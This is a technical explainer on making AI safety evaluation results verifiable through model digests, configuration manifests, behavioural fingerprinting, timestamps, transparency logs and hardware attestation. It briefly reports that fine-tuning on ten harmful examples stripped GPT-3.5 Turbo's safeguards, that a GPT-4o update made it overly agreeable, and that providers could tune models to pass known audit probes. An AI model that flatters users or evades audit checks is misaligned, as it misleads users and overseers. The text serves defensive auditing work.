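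Fine-tuning can undo safety training even when nobody intends it to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, but less. That model is now old, and the effect may differ in size for current ones, but a safety result should not carry over to a fine-tuned model without a new test.

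Some fine-tuned models come as an adapter, a small file that the software loads on top of the original weights. The original files still match their digests, although the combined model behaves differently. A claim about such a model has to identify both the original weights and the adapter.

A signed derivation record can link a new version of a model to its source. In Sharif's proposed format, the record for a quantised model contains digests of the original weights, the compressed file and the compression program, along with the compression method. It also gives the largest and the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights for each layer. Verifiers can reject a model if these differences exceed a limit, since unusually large ones may indicate tampering.

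Such a record shows that the signer claims a file came from a particular source. Anyone with both files can recompute the differences. If the record is complete, they can also repeat the compression and compare digests, as Liu and Tsai did for seven of their eight test files. Repeating a fine-tuning run is much harder, because training is expensive and rarely produces the same weights twice.

The derivation record does not establish that the two versions behave alike. In the attack that Egashira and colleagues demonstrated, the original developer prepares the weights in advance, so the person who compresses the model can be honest and use an ordinary method. The record would be true, and the differences might well be within normal limits. The record still helps trace which copies came from a faulty model, but the evaluator in the example would need to rerun the 500 prompts on the compressed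 copy and sign a second result. This would take little compute compared with training the model.

### Hosted models

Customers of a hosted model can't hash its files, so they usually identify the model by the name they send with each request. The provider can change the weights, system prompt, filters or serving software without changing that name, and often has good reasons to do so.

In April 2025, users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI attributed the change to an update that gave too much weight to users' immediate approval, and withdrew the update within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their results still applied.

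Ristea and Mavroudis give a formal account of this problem. Let i be an identifier, such as a model name, and let c be the circumstances of a request, including its time, the user and the region. The resolution r(i; c) is the configuration that the identifier leads to in those circumstances. The identifier has referential stability over a context C, which is a set of such circumstances, if

r(i; c) = s for every c in C,

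where s is a single configuration. Stability therefore depends on the context as well as the identifier. A model name might be stable for one customer for an afternoon but not for all customers for a year.

A claim that relies on the identifier is bound if the identifier leads to an actual configuration and remains stable throughout the context in which people will use the claim. Otherwise the claim is unbound. Suppose the evaluator tests a hosted model in November and publishes the 2.4% result under the model's name for use throughout the following year. If the provider replaces a safety filter in March, the claim is unbound for that year. The figure may still be right for the November configuration, and by chance for the new one too, but a customer can't tell from the name.

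The definition separates two assertions in every safety claim. The first is that the evaluator tested some configuration and got a certain result, and the second is that the customer is using the same configuration. Most criticism of evaluations concerns the first assertion, for example whether the test was well designed. Even a perfect test is of little use to the customer if the second is false.

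### The fingerprint study

Providers could solve much of the problem by returning a reliable identifier with each reply. OpenAI came closest with its system_fingerprint field, which is supposed to identify the configuration that handled a request. OpenAI advised developers to treat a change in the field as a sign that the system had changed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field could serve as a stable identifier.

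They collected 69,600 fingerprints from six OpenAI model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each. Each measurement consisted of 100 identical requests with randomness set to its minimum. All requests used the same prompt, settings and US account, so nothing on the customer's side should have changed the fingerprint. Four of the names included a date, which is meant to fix the version.

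| Model | Date in the name | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the commonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 37 | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o | 20 November 2024 | 77 | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 129 | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o | None | 137 | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 163 | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 223 | 7.2% |

Even the most stable name, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, had 37 fingerprints, and the most common of these accounted for less than a fifth of the replies. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the field cannot serve as a stable reference for evaluations.

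That conclusion is sound, but the study doesn't show that OpenAI changed the models. The field's exact meaning is undocumented, and a new fingerprint might reflect different hardware or a software update instead of different weights. The study measured each name 116 times, sending 100 identical requests each time. Four names had more than 116 fingerprints, so some measurements must have returned more than one. This looks more like a provider spreading requests over many differently configured machines than like hundreds of successive versions of a model.

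Ristea and Mavroudis count hardware and serving software as part of the configuration, since either can affect a model's replies. But they define an identifier as unstable only if it leads to materially different configurations, and they did not measure whether replies differed between fingerprints. A stricter test would be to run a benchmark repeatedly and compare the results for each fingerprint.

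The field does seem to distinguish some model versions. The name gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which was 94% of the dated name's total. According to OpenAI's documentation, the undated name pointed to that version at the time. The two other dated versions of GPT-4o shared no fingerprints with any other name. But the field also varies for other reasons that outsiders can't isolate. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer interface, so customers now have even less information for identifying the version they are using.

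### Recognising a model by its replies

Without a reliable identifier, an outsider can still try to recognise a hosted model by its behaviour. In behavioural fingerprinting, the outsider sends a fixed set of questions, called probes, and stores a summary of the replies. Later, anyone can send the same probes and check whether the new replies fit the stored summary. The method needs no help from the provider, and confidence in the result grows with the number of probes.

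The evaluator's own test would make a poor fingerprint because one repeat could easily miss an important change to the model. Suppose the true rate of harmful replies stays at 2.4% and replies are independent. The number of harmful replies in 500 then has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.024 × 0.976), or about 3.4, so more than 95% of repeat tests would produce between 5 and 19. If the provider changed the model and the true rate doubled to 4.8%, a repeat test would produce 24 on average, but about one in six would still produce 19 or fewer.

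Purpose-built probes do better because their designers choose questions that different models answer differently. Ristea and Mavroudis cite one method, LLMmap, that distinguished 42 versions of language models with more than 95% accuracy using eight queries. But such methods mostly identify which known model is behind a service. They are less suited to detecting a small change in a model that keeps its name, and some deliberately average out minor variation. A useful method would have to tolerate harmless variation between machines and still detect a new safety filter.

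A dishonest provider is harder to catch because it can adjust the new model to give the old answers to any probes it recognises. Comparing those answers will then not reveal the change. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some probes, so that others can repeat the check, and keeping a changing set secret. If the secret probes show a change but the public ones don't, the provider may have tuned its model to the public set. The secret probes need to look like ordinary traffic and come from various accounts and locations.

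Fingerprinting is a reasonable fallback for researchers who want to know whether a changed model might explain a failed replication. It is too weak to support a regulatory decision against a provider with a reason to hide a change. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend hardware attestation for such decisions. Under attestation, a changed configuration produces a different signed report, but the provider has to take part and install suitable equipment.

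### A full identifier for the 2.4% result

The digest d in the example identifies the model's files, and the result also depends on how the evaluator ran them. A full identifier would cover each of the following parts:

| Part | How it could change the 2.4% | What the claim should record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and accompanying files | Another version may refuse different requests | Root digest and hashing settings |
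| System prompt | Instructions can make refusals more or less likely | Digest of the exact text |
| Filters | A filter can block harmful replies before anyone sees them | Name, version and digest of each, or a statement that there were none |
| Tools and retrieval | Search results or documents can supply harmful material | List of tools, with versions and permissions |
| Sampling settings | More randomness can produce replies that rarely appear otherwise | Temperature, length limit and similar values |
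| Serving software and hardware | Small differences in arithmetic can change a reply | Program version, numerical precision and type of processor |

The evaluator can put these entries in a configuration manifest and use the manifest's digest as the subject. Any change to an entry then produces a new digest. This extends the OMS approach from the model's files to the whole system that the evaluator tested.

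If the claim required an exact match on everything, the result would expire whenever the provider moved the model to newer processors, which might happen every few months with no measurable effect on harmful replies. The evaluator could instead require an exact match for the weights, system prompt, filters and tools, and allow a stated range of hardware and software. To justify the range, it should repeat the test on a few machines. The signed claim must state which parts may vary, or each verifier will decide for itself what counts as the same model.

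Providers may also want to keep a system prompt or filter secret. A digest lets the evaluator commit to the exact text without publishing it, and an auditor who later receives the text can confirm that it matches. But if the prompt is short or predictable, an outsider could guess it and check the guess against the digest. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing and giving that value only to the auditor.

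For a model that people download, a verifier can check the file digests and match its own settings to the rest of the evaluator's manifest. For a hosted model, only the provider can see the whole configuration. The provider could sign a statement that its service matches the manifest, which would give customers a definite promise to hold it to but no independent evidence. Stronger evidence requires methods such as the Attestable Audits protocol, which uses protected hardware, or FlashProve, which uses cryptographic proof.

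## When a claim is valid

A claim can have a sound signature, a trusted signer and a matching subject, and still be out of date. Suppose the evaluator in the 2.4% example finds a grading error a week after signing and publishes a corrected result. The signature on the first result will still pass the mathematical check, because the evaluator did sign it. The verifier can learn of the correction only from something outside that signature. *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026) describes the same limit in certified security products. A certificate records which version and configuration the assessors examined, and does not establish that the product is secure today.

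### Four dates

Four dates affect whether a verifier should still rely on a claim:

- The evaluation time is when the evaluator ran the 500 prompts, say 26 to 28 October 2026.
- The signing time is when the evaluator signed the result, 2 November.
- The expiry date is one that somebody sets in advance. A certificate's expiry date ends the period in which its key may make new signatures. A claim can have its own expiry date, after which nobody should rely on it.
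- The revocation date is when somebody withdraws a key, certificate or claim early.

To get a trusted timestamp, the signer sends a digest of the signature to a time-stamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the two together. If the authority is honest, the timestamp proves that the data existed at or before the stated time (Buchanan, 2026, *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*).

A timestamp lets a signature outlive its certificate. Let the certificate run from a to b, let r be the revocation date, if there is one, and let t be the time on the timestamp. The verifier accepts an old signature if

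a ≤ t ≤ b and t < r.

The authority can't stamp a signature that doesn't exist yet, so the signer must have made it before the certificate expired and before r. If someone stole the key, r should be the date of the theft, which may be long before anyone noticed. Microsoft never established when it lost its key. An owner who doesn't know the date has to choose an early one, which also invalidates some genuine signatures.

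A timestamp shows that a signed statement existed by a certain date, but not how long before. An evaluator could test a model in March and sign the result in November, so the statement should give the evaluation dates separately. The evaluator can also get a timestamp on the model's replies as soon as the run ends, which at least shows that the replies existed by then.

### Replay, rollback and freeze

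Software updates have the same problem, because an old version of a program has a genuine signature but may have known security holes. The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for distributing updates safely. It grew out of research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software.

Replay means presenting an old signed message as if it were current. The Update Framework's *Security* defines two attacks of this kind. In a rollback attack, the attacker supplies files older than those the recipient has already seen. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps supplying the files the recipient already has, so the recipient never learns that newer ones exist.

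Suppose the evaluator's correction raises the number of harmful replies from 12 to 17, or 3.4%, which is over the verifier's 3% limit. Someone who wants the model accepted could use a rollback, showing the first result to a verifier that has already received the correction, or a freeze, stopping the correction from reaching a verifier that has received only the first result.

Version numbers prevent the rollback. The verifier remembers the highest version it has accepted and rejects anything lower. But a verifier that has never seen the evaluator's results has nothing to remember, and a frozen verifier never receives a higher number. TUF therefore adds a short-lived signed statement of what is current, and divides the signing among four roles:

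| TUF role | What it signs | Equivalent for an evaluator | Key storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys of the other roles | Its list of valid keys | Offline |
| Targets | Digests of the files | Digests of its signed results | Offline |
| Snapshot | Version numbers of all current lists | Which lists of results are current | Offline |
| Timestamp | Digest of the current snapshot | A daily statement that the snapshot is still current | Online |

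The recipient first updates its copy of the root list. It then fetches the timestamp statement and checks its signature, version number and expiry date. The digest in that statement identifies the right snapshot, the snapshot identifies the right list of files, and the list identifies the file. Every list named in an earlier snapshot must also appear in the new one. For an evaluator, this rule would stop a distributor from quietly dropping a list of unfavourable results that the recipient already knew about.

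An automated process signs the timestamp statement, so its key has to stay on a connected computer, where it is easier to steal. Because roles are separated, a thief with only that key could make an old snapshot look current for longer but could not add a false result.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular statements heartbeats and says they are by far the most controversial part of TUF because they address a narrow threat. The threat is broader for safety claims, since a developer or distributor may have a commercial reason to hide an unfavorable correction.

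Heartbeats also require the evaluator to keep signing new statements. If the evaluator signs one every s days and each lasts L days, an attacker can hide a correction for at most L days, and the evaluator's service can be down for L − s days before verifiers start to reject good results. With daily statements that last a week, those limits are seven days and six days. The verifier also needs a correct clock. TUF can't force an update through a blocked connection, but it lets the verifier detect the problem.

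### Why C2PA manifests outlive their certificates

C2PA instead prioritizes keeping a news picture checkable decades after the camera's certificate has expired. According to *Content Credentials*, version 2.3 of its specification, a manifest with a trusted timestamp can be validated indefinitely, because the validator (C2PA's term for checking software) can determine whether the certificate was valid and unrevoked when the manifest was signed. C2PA keeps a separate list of trusted time-stamping authorities for this purpose.

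C2PA's security guidance lists two further advantages. The signing software can fetch the certificate's revocation status when it makes the manifest, so the viewer's software doesn't have to fetch it later. An authority can also revoke only the signatures made after a certain time. Both help people check files offline, which is one of C2PA's design goals.

The reasoning is sound for ordinary expiry, because a picture taken during a certificate's term is just as trustworthy after the term ends. It is weaker for stolen keys, because a status report fetched at signing can't include a theft the owner discovers a month later. The viewer's software therefore still needs to check the current status.

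### The formal analysis of C2PA

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026) is the first published formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. It covers version 2.2 of the specification, several validators, version 0.1 of the programme that certifies products as conforming, and the use of C2PA with RFC 3161, the internet standard for trusted timestamps.

The team used CPSA, a program that analyses cryptographic protocols. The user describes what each honest participant sends and expects to receive, and CPSA assumes that an attacker controls the messages between them. CPSA then searches for every essentially different way the exchange could go. If honest participants can finish an exchange with different beliefs about the same fact, the protocol does not guarantee agreement on it.

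C2PA claims two security goals. The researchers added three that they consider essential for any such system, and concluded that C2PA meets none of the five:

| Goal | Set by | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Validators detect changes to the manifest | C2PA | They may accept signatures from stolen keys |
| Validators detect changes to the protected parts of the file | C2PA | The same |
| Signing software and validator agree on the timestamp | The researchers | An attacker can replace the timestamp |
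| Validators agree with each other | The researchers | One accepts a file that another rejects |
| Validators detect a change anywhere in the file | The researchers | A signature can leave out parts of the file |

The disagreement over timestamps arises because the timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it. Golaszewski and colleagues replaced the timestamp on a picture, and validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

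An honest authority stamps only the current time, so the attacker can make a manifest look newer but not older. For a safety test, looking newer is more useful to the attacker because a stale result would appear recent. The researchers recommend putting time evidence inside the signed data. If the signed data contains a timestamp t₁ and the finished signature has another, t₂, the signer must have signed between t₁ and t₂, and an attacker can replace only t₂.

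The revocation problem arises because the C2PA specification makes revocation checks optional. A validator can therefore conform to the specification and still accept a manifest signed with a key that its owner has reported stolen. The researchers found conforming validators that did so. In the Nikon case, Adobe's Inspect tool still showed the AI picture's signature as valid months after the revocation, while another conforming tool, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid. Neither tool showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

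C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect privacy. It allows only the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the validator asks an online service about one certificate. The service can therefore learn who is examining which signer's pictures. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend revocation lists, which C2PA forbids. A validator would download the whole list and search it privately. Their argument is stronger, particularly since many people check files in ways that reveal more than an OCSP request does. McCollum (2026), in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, notes the study's finding that online checking services receive the whole file and the user's internet address.

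Some manifests also stop validating sooner than C2PA promises. A file from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but not a year later, although nobody had changed it. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. Timestamps are optional in C2PA, and without one a validator can't tell whether the signature predates the certificate's expiration.

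A timestamp also does not protect bytes that the signature leaves out. The researchers changed the location recorded in a picture from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, because the signature did not cover that field. In October 2026, Buchanan showed that a signer can exploit such gaps by getting a genuine timestamp and altering the picture afterwards. Buchanan recommends that C2PA specify, for each file format, exactly which parts a signature may leave out, and that validators enforce the list.

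The conclusion that C2PA fails all five goals holds for the two goals C2PA claims only if an attacker has a compromised key. If the key is safe, a correct validator will detect changes to the manifest and to the protected parts of the file. But signers do lose control of their keys, and revocation exists for that case, so making the revocation check optional is a serious design fault.

C2PA does not appear to have published a reply. Version 2.3, which C2PA dates to December 2025, lets signing software declare which version of the specification it followed. The researchers had blamed the lack of this information for some of the contradictory results. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) reports that the certification programme now defines security levels for signing certificates, so that a checking tool can distinguish a well-protected device from a weak one. These levels apply to the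 signer and do not require validators to check for revocation. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

### Ten-minute certificates

Sigstore's certificates expire after ten minutes, which reduces the need for revocation. But they depend heavily on evidence of when the signer signed, and several faults in 2026 involved that evidence.

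*No, not RSA-2048*, published on 3 December by the software security company Chainguard, describes the most serious flaw. An attacker who stole one login token could keep producing acceptable signatures long after the ten-minute certificate had expired. The flaw arose from how Sigstore checked public keys combined with how it handled timestamps, neither of which was broken on its own. Chainguard reported it on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day.

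Two other faults were simpler and had low severity ratings. OSV's *GHSA-wfqv-66vq-46rm* (2026) records that cosign could accept a signature even though a certificate higher in the chain had expired, if the user had skipped the transparency log check. OSV's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026) records that a Sigstore library did not compare the signing time with the validity period of a long-lived key. A program that checks a signature but not its date works normally until somebody presents an expired key, so developers should test their verifiers with expired keys and certificates as well as altered files.

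### How a transparency log works

An evaluator can rely on a transparency log to expose forged results only if nobody can change or remove entries undetected. Most logs let readers check for such tampering with a hash tree.

Suppose a small log has four entries:

1. The developer's signed list of model files
2. The evaluator's result of 2.4%
3. A second evaluator's result
4. The first evaluator's correction to 3.4%

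The log computes a digest of each entry, a₁ to a₄. It then hashes the digests in pairs, and hashes the results together, until only one value remains:

```
          R4
        /    \
       p      q
      / \    / \
    a1  a2  a3  a4
```

Here p = H(a₁, a₂), q = H(a₃, a₄) and R₄ = H(p, q), where H is the hash function. (Real logs also add a marker to each input, so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as an entry.) The top value, R₄, is called the root and depends on every entry. The log signs the root together with the number of entries.

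An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. To prove that the 2.4% result is there, the log supplies a₁ and q. The verifier computes a₂ from the result itself, then p from a₁ and a₂, then the root from p and q. If the computed root matches the signed R₄, the entry is in the log. This proof needs only two digests, and the number grows slowly as the log expands. A log with a million entries needs about 20 digests per proof, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

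A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log contains all of an older one. Suppose the verifier saved the root R₃ = H(p, a₃) when the log had three entries. After the evaluator adds the correction, the log supplies p, a₃ and a₄. The verifier first computes H(p, a₃) and compares it with the saved R₃. It then computes q from a₃ and a₄, and compares H(p, q) with the new R₄. If both match, the first three entries are unchanged. If the operator had altered the 2.4% result, a₂ and p would differ, and no set of digests could satisfy both comparisons.

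### Two histories and independent witnesses

These proofs do not stop a dishonest operator from keeping two logs. The operator could show one reader a log in which entry 4 is the correction to 3.4%, and another reader a log in which entry 4 is something harmless. Each version would be consistent with the first three entries, and each root would have a valid signature. This is called a split view, or equivocation.

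The two readers could expose the operator by comparing roots, because two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove misconduct. Most readers never contact each other, so some logs use independent witnesses, which are organisations that follow the log and remember its latest root. When the log offers a new root, each witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof succeeds. An honest witness that has signed the version with the correction will refuse to sign the version without it.

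A verifier can require signatures from k of n witnesses. To maintain two histories, the operator needs k signatures on each. Honest witnesses sign only one version, while dishonest ones may sign both, so the split fails if the number of dishonest witnesses is less than 2k − n. If the verifier requires four of five signatures, two dishonest witnesses can't enable a split, and the log can continue with one witness offline. With three of five, a single dishonest witness could be enough.

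The operator could also keep a reader from seeing updates by showing an old root with genuine witness signatures (a freeze attack). If the witnesses date their signatures, the verifier can reject roots that are too old, as in TUF.

### SCITT's status

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is an IETF project to standardise this kind of log for signed statements about products, including software. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025) describes the general design. A signer submits a statement to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its registration policy, adds it to a log and returns a signed receipt. The receipt contains proof that the statement is in the log, so anyone who has the statement and the receipt can check them without contacting the service.

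The IETF published the architecture in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard. The rest was unfinished in late November, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. The specification for communicating with a transparency service was with the editors for publication. The IETF's steering group was due to decide on one receipt format on 17 December, and another had just appeared as a first draft.

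The same page lists 39 related documents. Many are proposals for recording the actions of AI agents, and one is a proposal for registering evaluation criteria before a test. An evaluator could start using the architecture now, but details of the receipts are likely to change.

### What a log cannot prove

An inclusion proof shows that somebody published a claim. A dishonest evaluator can log a false result as easily as a true one, and the witnesses will sign the new root because they check only the log's history. But if somebody later repeats the test, the false entry becomes permanent evidence against its signer.

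A log also can't show what nobody submitted, such as unpublished evaluation runs. The simple tree above can't prove that an entry is absent, so a verifier with an inclusion proof for the 2.4% result can't tell whether a correction appears elsewhere in the log. To find out, it has to read the whole log, rely on a monitoring service that does, or use a different kind of tree that keeps entries sorted and can prove that one is missing. A signed heartbeat from the evaluator is simpler because it lists the current results.

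### What should end the 2.4% claim

Some events make a claim false, some leave it true but irrelevant, and others should not affect it. A verifier that treats all these events as revocation will reject good evidence.

| Event | Effect on the claim | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases a new checkpoint | Still true of the old files | Test the new one |
| A provider may have changed a hosted model | May no longer describe the service | Give the claim a short life |
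| The benchmark's maintainers correct its grading | The figure may be wrong | Regrade and replace the claim |
| The evaluator's certificate expires | None, with a timestamp from before expiry | Keep the claim |
| A thief copies the evaluator's key | Later signatures are unreliable | Revoke from the date of the theft |
| The evaluator loses its approval for misconduct | All its results are in doubt | Suspend them and retest |

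A new checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) already fails the digest check. Revoking the old result would deprive people who still use the old files of accurate information about them. Silent changes to hosted models are harder to detect. Having claims about these models expire after perhaps 30 or 90 days would limit the damage, though any such number is a compromise between retesting often and risking reliance on a stale result.

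If the benchmark's maintainers change only the grading rules, the evaluator can regrade the 500 saved replies without running the model again. If they replace some of the prompts, the evaluator has to repeat at least that part of the test. Either way, the evaluator should sign a new claim that gives the digest of the old one and the reason for replacing it. The maintainers can also publish a signed notice that version v is faulty. A verifier that checks for such notices would be protected even if the evaluator did nothing. The developer should not be able to withdraw the evaluator's results, since it would be tempted to withdraw unfavorable ones.

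The right response to an evaluator's withdrawal depends on the reason. If the evaluator simply closes, its past results are as accurate as before, but nobody will correct them. Its heartbeats will stop, and verifiers that require them will reject all its results within days. A closing evaluator should therefore transfer the heartbeat role to a successor, or sign a longer-lasting final statement that no further corrections will follow.

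## Evaluations attested by hardware or cryptographic proof

An evaluator can count 60 harmful replies, report 12, and still give the report a valid signature. Repeating the test would expose the lie, but few outsiders have the model, the prompts and the money to do so. Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs instead provide evidence about the original run. In hardware attestation, a processor signs a report identifying the program that carried out the test. A cryptographic proof is extra data, published by whoever ran the model, that nobody could in practice produce for replies from a different model.

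### How a processor measures a program

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the people who run the machine. The isolated area is called an enclave. Older designs such as Intel SGX protect a single application. Newer ones, including AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and AWS Nitro Enclaves, protect a whole virtual machine, which can hold a language model.

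As the enclave starts, the hardware computes a digest, called the measurement, of the code it loads. Many systems compute it step by step in a register. For each component c, the hardware replaces the register's value r with H(r, H(c)), where H is the hash function. The final value therefore depends on every component and the order in which they were loaded.

The program can then ask for an attestation report. The hardware signs r together with a short block of data u that the program supplies, using a private key that software can't extract. The hardware's maker issues a certificate for that key. In Intel SGX, the report also includes version numbers and shows whether the enclave is in debug mode (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024, *LAMINATOR*).

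The measurement covers only what the hardware loads at the start. A model of many gigabytes usually loads later, so the program inside the enclave hashes it and puts the digest in u. The hardware attests that this program supplied u, but not that u is correct. A verifier therefore has to check in the source code that the program hashes the same model it runs.

A verifier who receives such a report needs to confirm five things:

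1. The signature leads through valid certificates to a hardware maker it trusts.
2. The measurement matches a program on its approved list, ideally one that anybody can rebuild from published source code.
3. Debug mode is off, and the version numbers include the latest security fixes.
4. The report is fresh, because it contains a random value the verifier has just sent, or has a trusted timestamp if it supports a published result.
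5. The digests in u match the model, benchmark and result in the claim.

### Attestable Audits step by step

Developers rarely want to give an evaluator their model's weights, and evaluators don't want to give a developer their prompts, since the developer could train on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose that both sides send their secrets to an enclave that neither of them controls. Their protocol has four stages:

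1. Preparation, which is optional. The enclave starts from a published program, generates a key pair and obtains a report that contains the public key. The developer checks the report and sends the model, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it. The enclave compresses the model and publishes an attestation that links the digest of the original to the digest of the compressed copy.
2. Audit. A new enclave receives the model from the developer, and the test code and prompts from the evaluator, all encrypted. It runs the test in a sandbox, which stops malicious code in either party's files from tampering with the enclave's own records. The test code outputs a single overall result, R.
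3. Publication. The enclave obtains a report that ties R to the digests of the model, the test code and the prompts, and publishes it in a transparency log.
4. Inference, the running of the model for users. The serving enclave downloads the earlier attestations, hashes the model that the developer loads, and stops if the digest is wrong. Each reply comes with a fresh attestation that links the model, R, the prompt and the reply.

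The last stage addresses the weakness of claims about hosted models, because customers no longer have to trust the provider about which model they are using. The digest covers only the model, so a real deployment would also need to hash the system prompt and any filters, for instance through a configuration manifest.

Publishing only R keeps the prompts secret, but outsiders then can't recount the 12 harmful replies and must rely on the attested test code to have counted correctly. Schnabl and colleagues also leave out some details that a working system would need, including protection against replay of old messages. The preparation stage is meant to let a developer serve the full model based on an audit of the compressed one, but the hardware attests only that one came from the other, which doesn't establish that they behave alike.

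### What the prototype measured

For the prototype, Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight, in an AWS Nitro enclave. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge (MMLU), summary quality, and whether the model gave toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model without an enclave, on four and on eight processor cores, and a 16-bit version on a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs language models.

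| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| MMLU answers correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

The enclave's toxicity rate is the running example's 12 replies out of 500. Repeat tests at that rate would usually give between 5 and 19 toxic replies, so the four toxicity figures don't show a real difference between the set-ups. With 500 prompts, every rate would be a multiple of 0.2%, so the 1.7% and 58.9% figures must come from a different number of prompts. Readers can resolve this discrepancy only if a claim gives counts as well as percentages. The GPU scored better on knowledge and summaries because it ran a more precise version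 of the model with a longer context, not because it had no enclave.

The paper's introduction gives the cost as 2.2 times that of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of a GPU, and the conclusion repeats the second figure for the prototype as a whole. But the 21.7 compares two set-ups without an enclave. The factors multiply:

- Enclave against the same four cores without one: 5.80 / 2.61 ≈ 2.2
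- Those four cores against the GPU: 2.61 / 0.12 ≈ 21.7
- Enclave against the GPU: 2.2 × 21.7 ≈ 48

Most of the extra time and expense thus comes from running the model without a GPU. The expense is small for a model of this size. If replies average 300 tokens, generating 500 of them costs about $8.70 in the enclave and 18 cents on the GPU. The delay is a bigger problem, because the enclave takes nearly 23 hours and the GPU takes 12 minutes. At the enclave's speed, a test with long conversations or many thousands of prompts would be impractical.

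Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with their own protected mode to reduce the overhead to about five times. Such hardware has since entered commercial use, and speed is no longer the main obstacle to attested evaluations. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes several companies that serve models from GPUs in protected machines. One of them, Phala, received 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from a single reseller in the month before 11 November 2026.

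### Laminator and receipts for single runs

Laminator, which Duddu and colleagues built on Intel SGX, covers more of a model's history than Attestable Audits does. It produces signed evidence for "property cards", which include descriptions of datasets, ordinary model cards, and a new "inference card" for a single reply. One attestation can bind a model's digest to the digests of its training data and settings. Another can bind the same digest to an accuracy score, and a third to one prompt and reply. The verifier links these attestations by matching digests, which ties the score to a model with a known training history.

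Laminator relies on certificates from outside organisations for facts an enclave can't observe, such as who collected a dataset or whether the people in it consented. The verifier must therefore trust the hardware maker for computations and the certifiers for everything else.

Laminator runs ordinary Python programs in an enclave using a tool called Gramine, whose configuration file lists the outside files a program may open. The enclave's measurement includes the digests of files marked "trusted", but files marked "allowed" are not checked. If a developer marked the benchmark as "allowed", the host could replace its prompts without changing the measurement. A verifier should therefore read the configuration file along with the source code, or require the program to hash the benchmark.

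Tsyrulnikov's proposed Attested Inference Receipts are narrower, since each covers one run of a model. Five hundred receipts could show that a model in protected hardware gave 500 particular replies, but not that a grader judged them correctly or that the evaluator presented every receipt. An evaluator could obtain 550 receipts and leave out those for the 50 worst replies. Receipts are better suited to disputes about individual replies, and an attestation over the whole test is better for supporting a rate such as 2.4%.

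### What the verifier still has to trust

The first risk is the hardware maker, which controls the keys that give every report its authority. With AWS Nitro, the maker is also the host. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that verifiers can choose which attestation to believe. This makes forgery harder but makes it more likely that the model or the prompts will leak. If each platform has an independent 10% chance of being broken, a forger who must break two platforms succeeds with probability 1%, but the chance that at least one platform leaks the secrets rises from 10% to 19%.

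Somebody also has to decide which measurements to approve. A measurement is a digest, so it is meaningless until a competent person has read the source code and confirmed that it produces that digest. Every program update creates a new measurement. Teemoon, a small company that makes an app for the provider NEAR AI, has reviewed dozens of the provider's program images since July 2026. Miller found no professional audits in this field except one in 2025, which covered software that several of these providers share. Four volunteer reviews of another provider, Venice, including Miller's own, all missed a flaw that let anyone in control of its servers read the model's answers. For an evaluation, the approved program can be much smaller and change less often, so a thorough review is more realistic.

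Attestation does not force the host to use the protection. In November 2026 an attacker broke into a Phala server that was running in a developer bypass mode, so the hardware did nothing to stop the attack. Miller reports that someone had already raised similar problems with the company. Customers are protected only if their software checks each attestation report and stops when one is missing.

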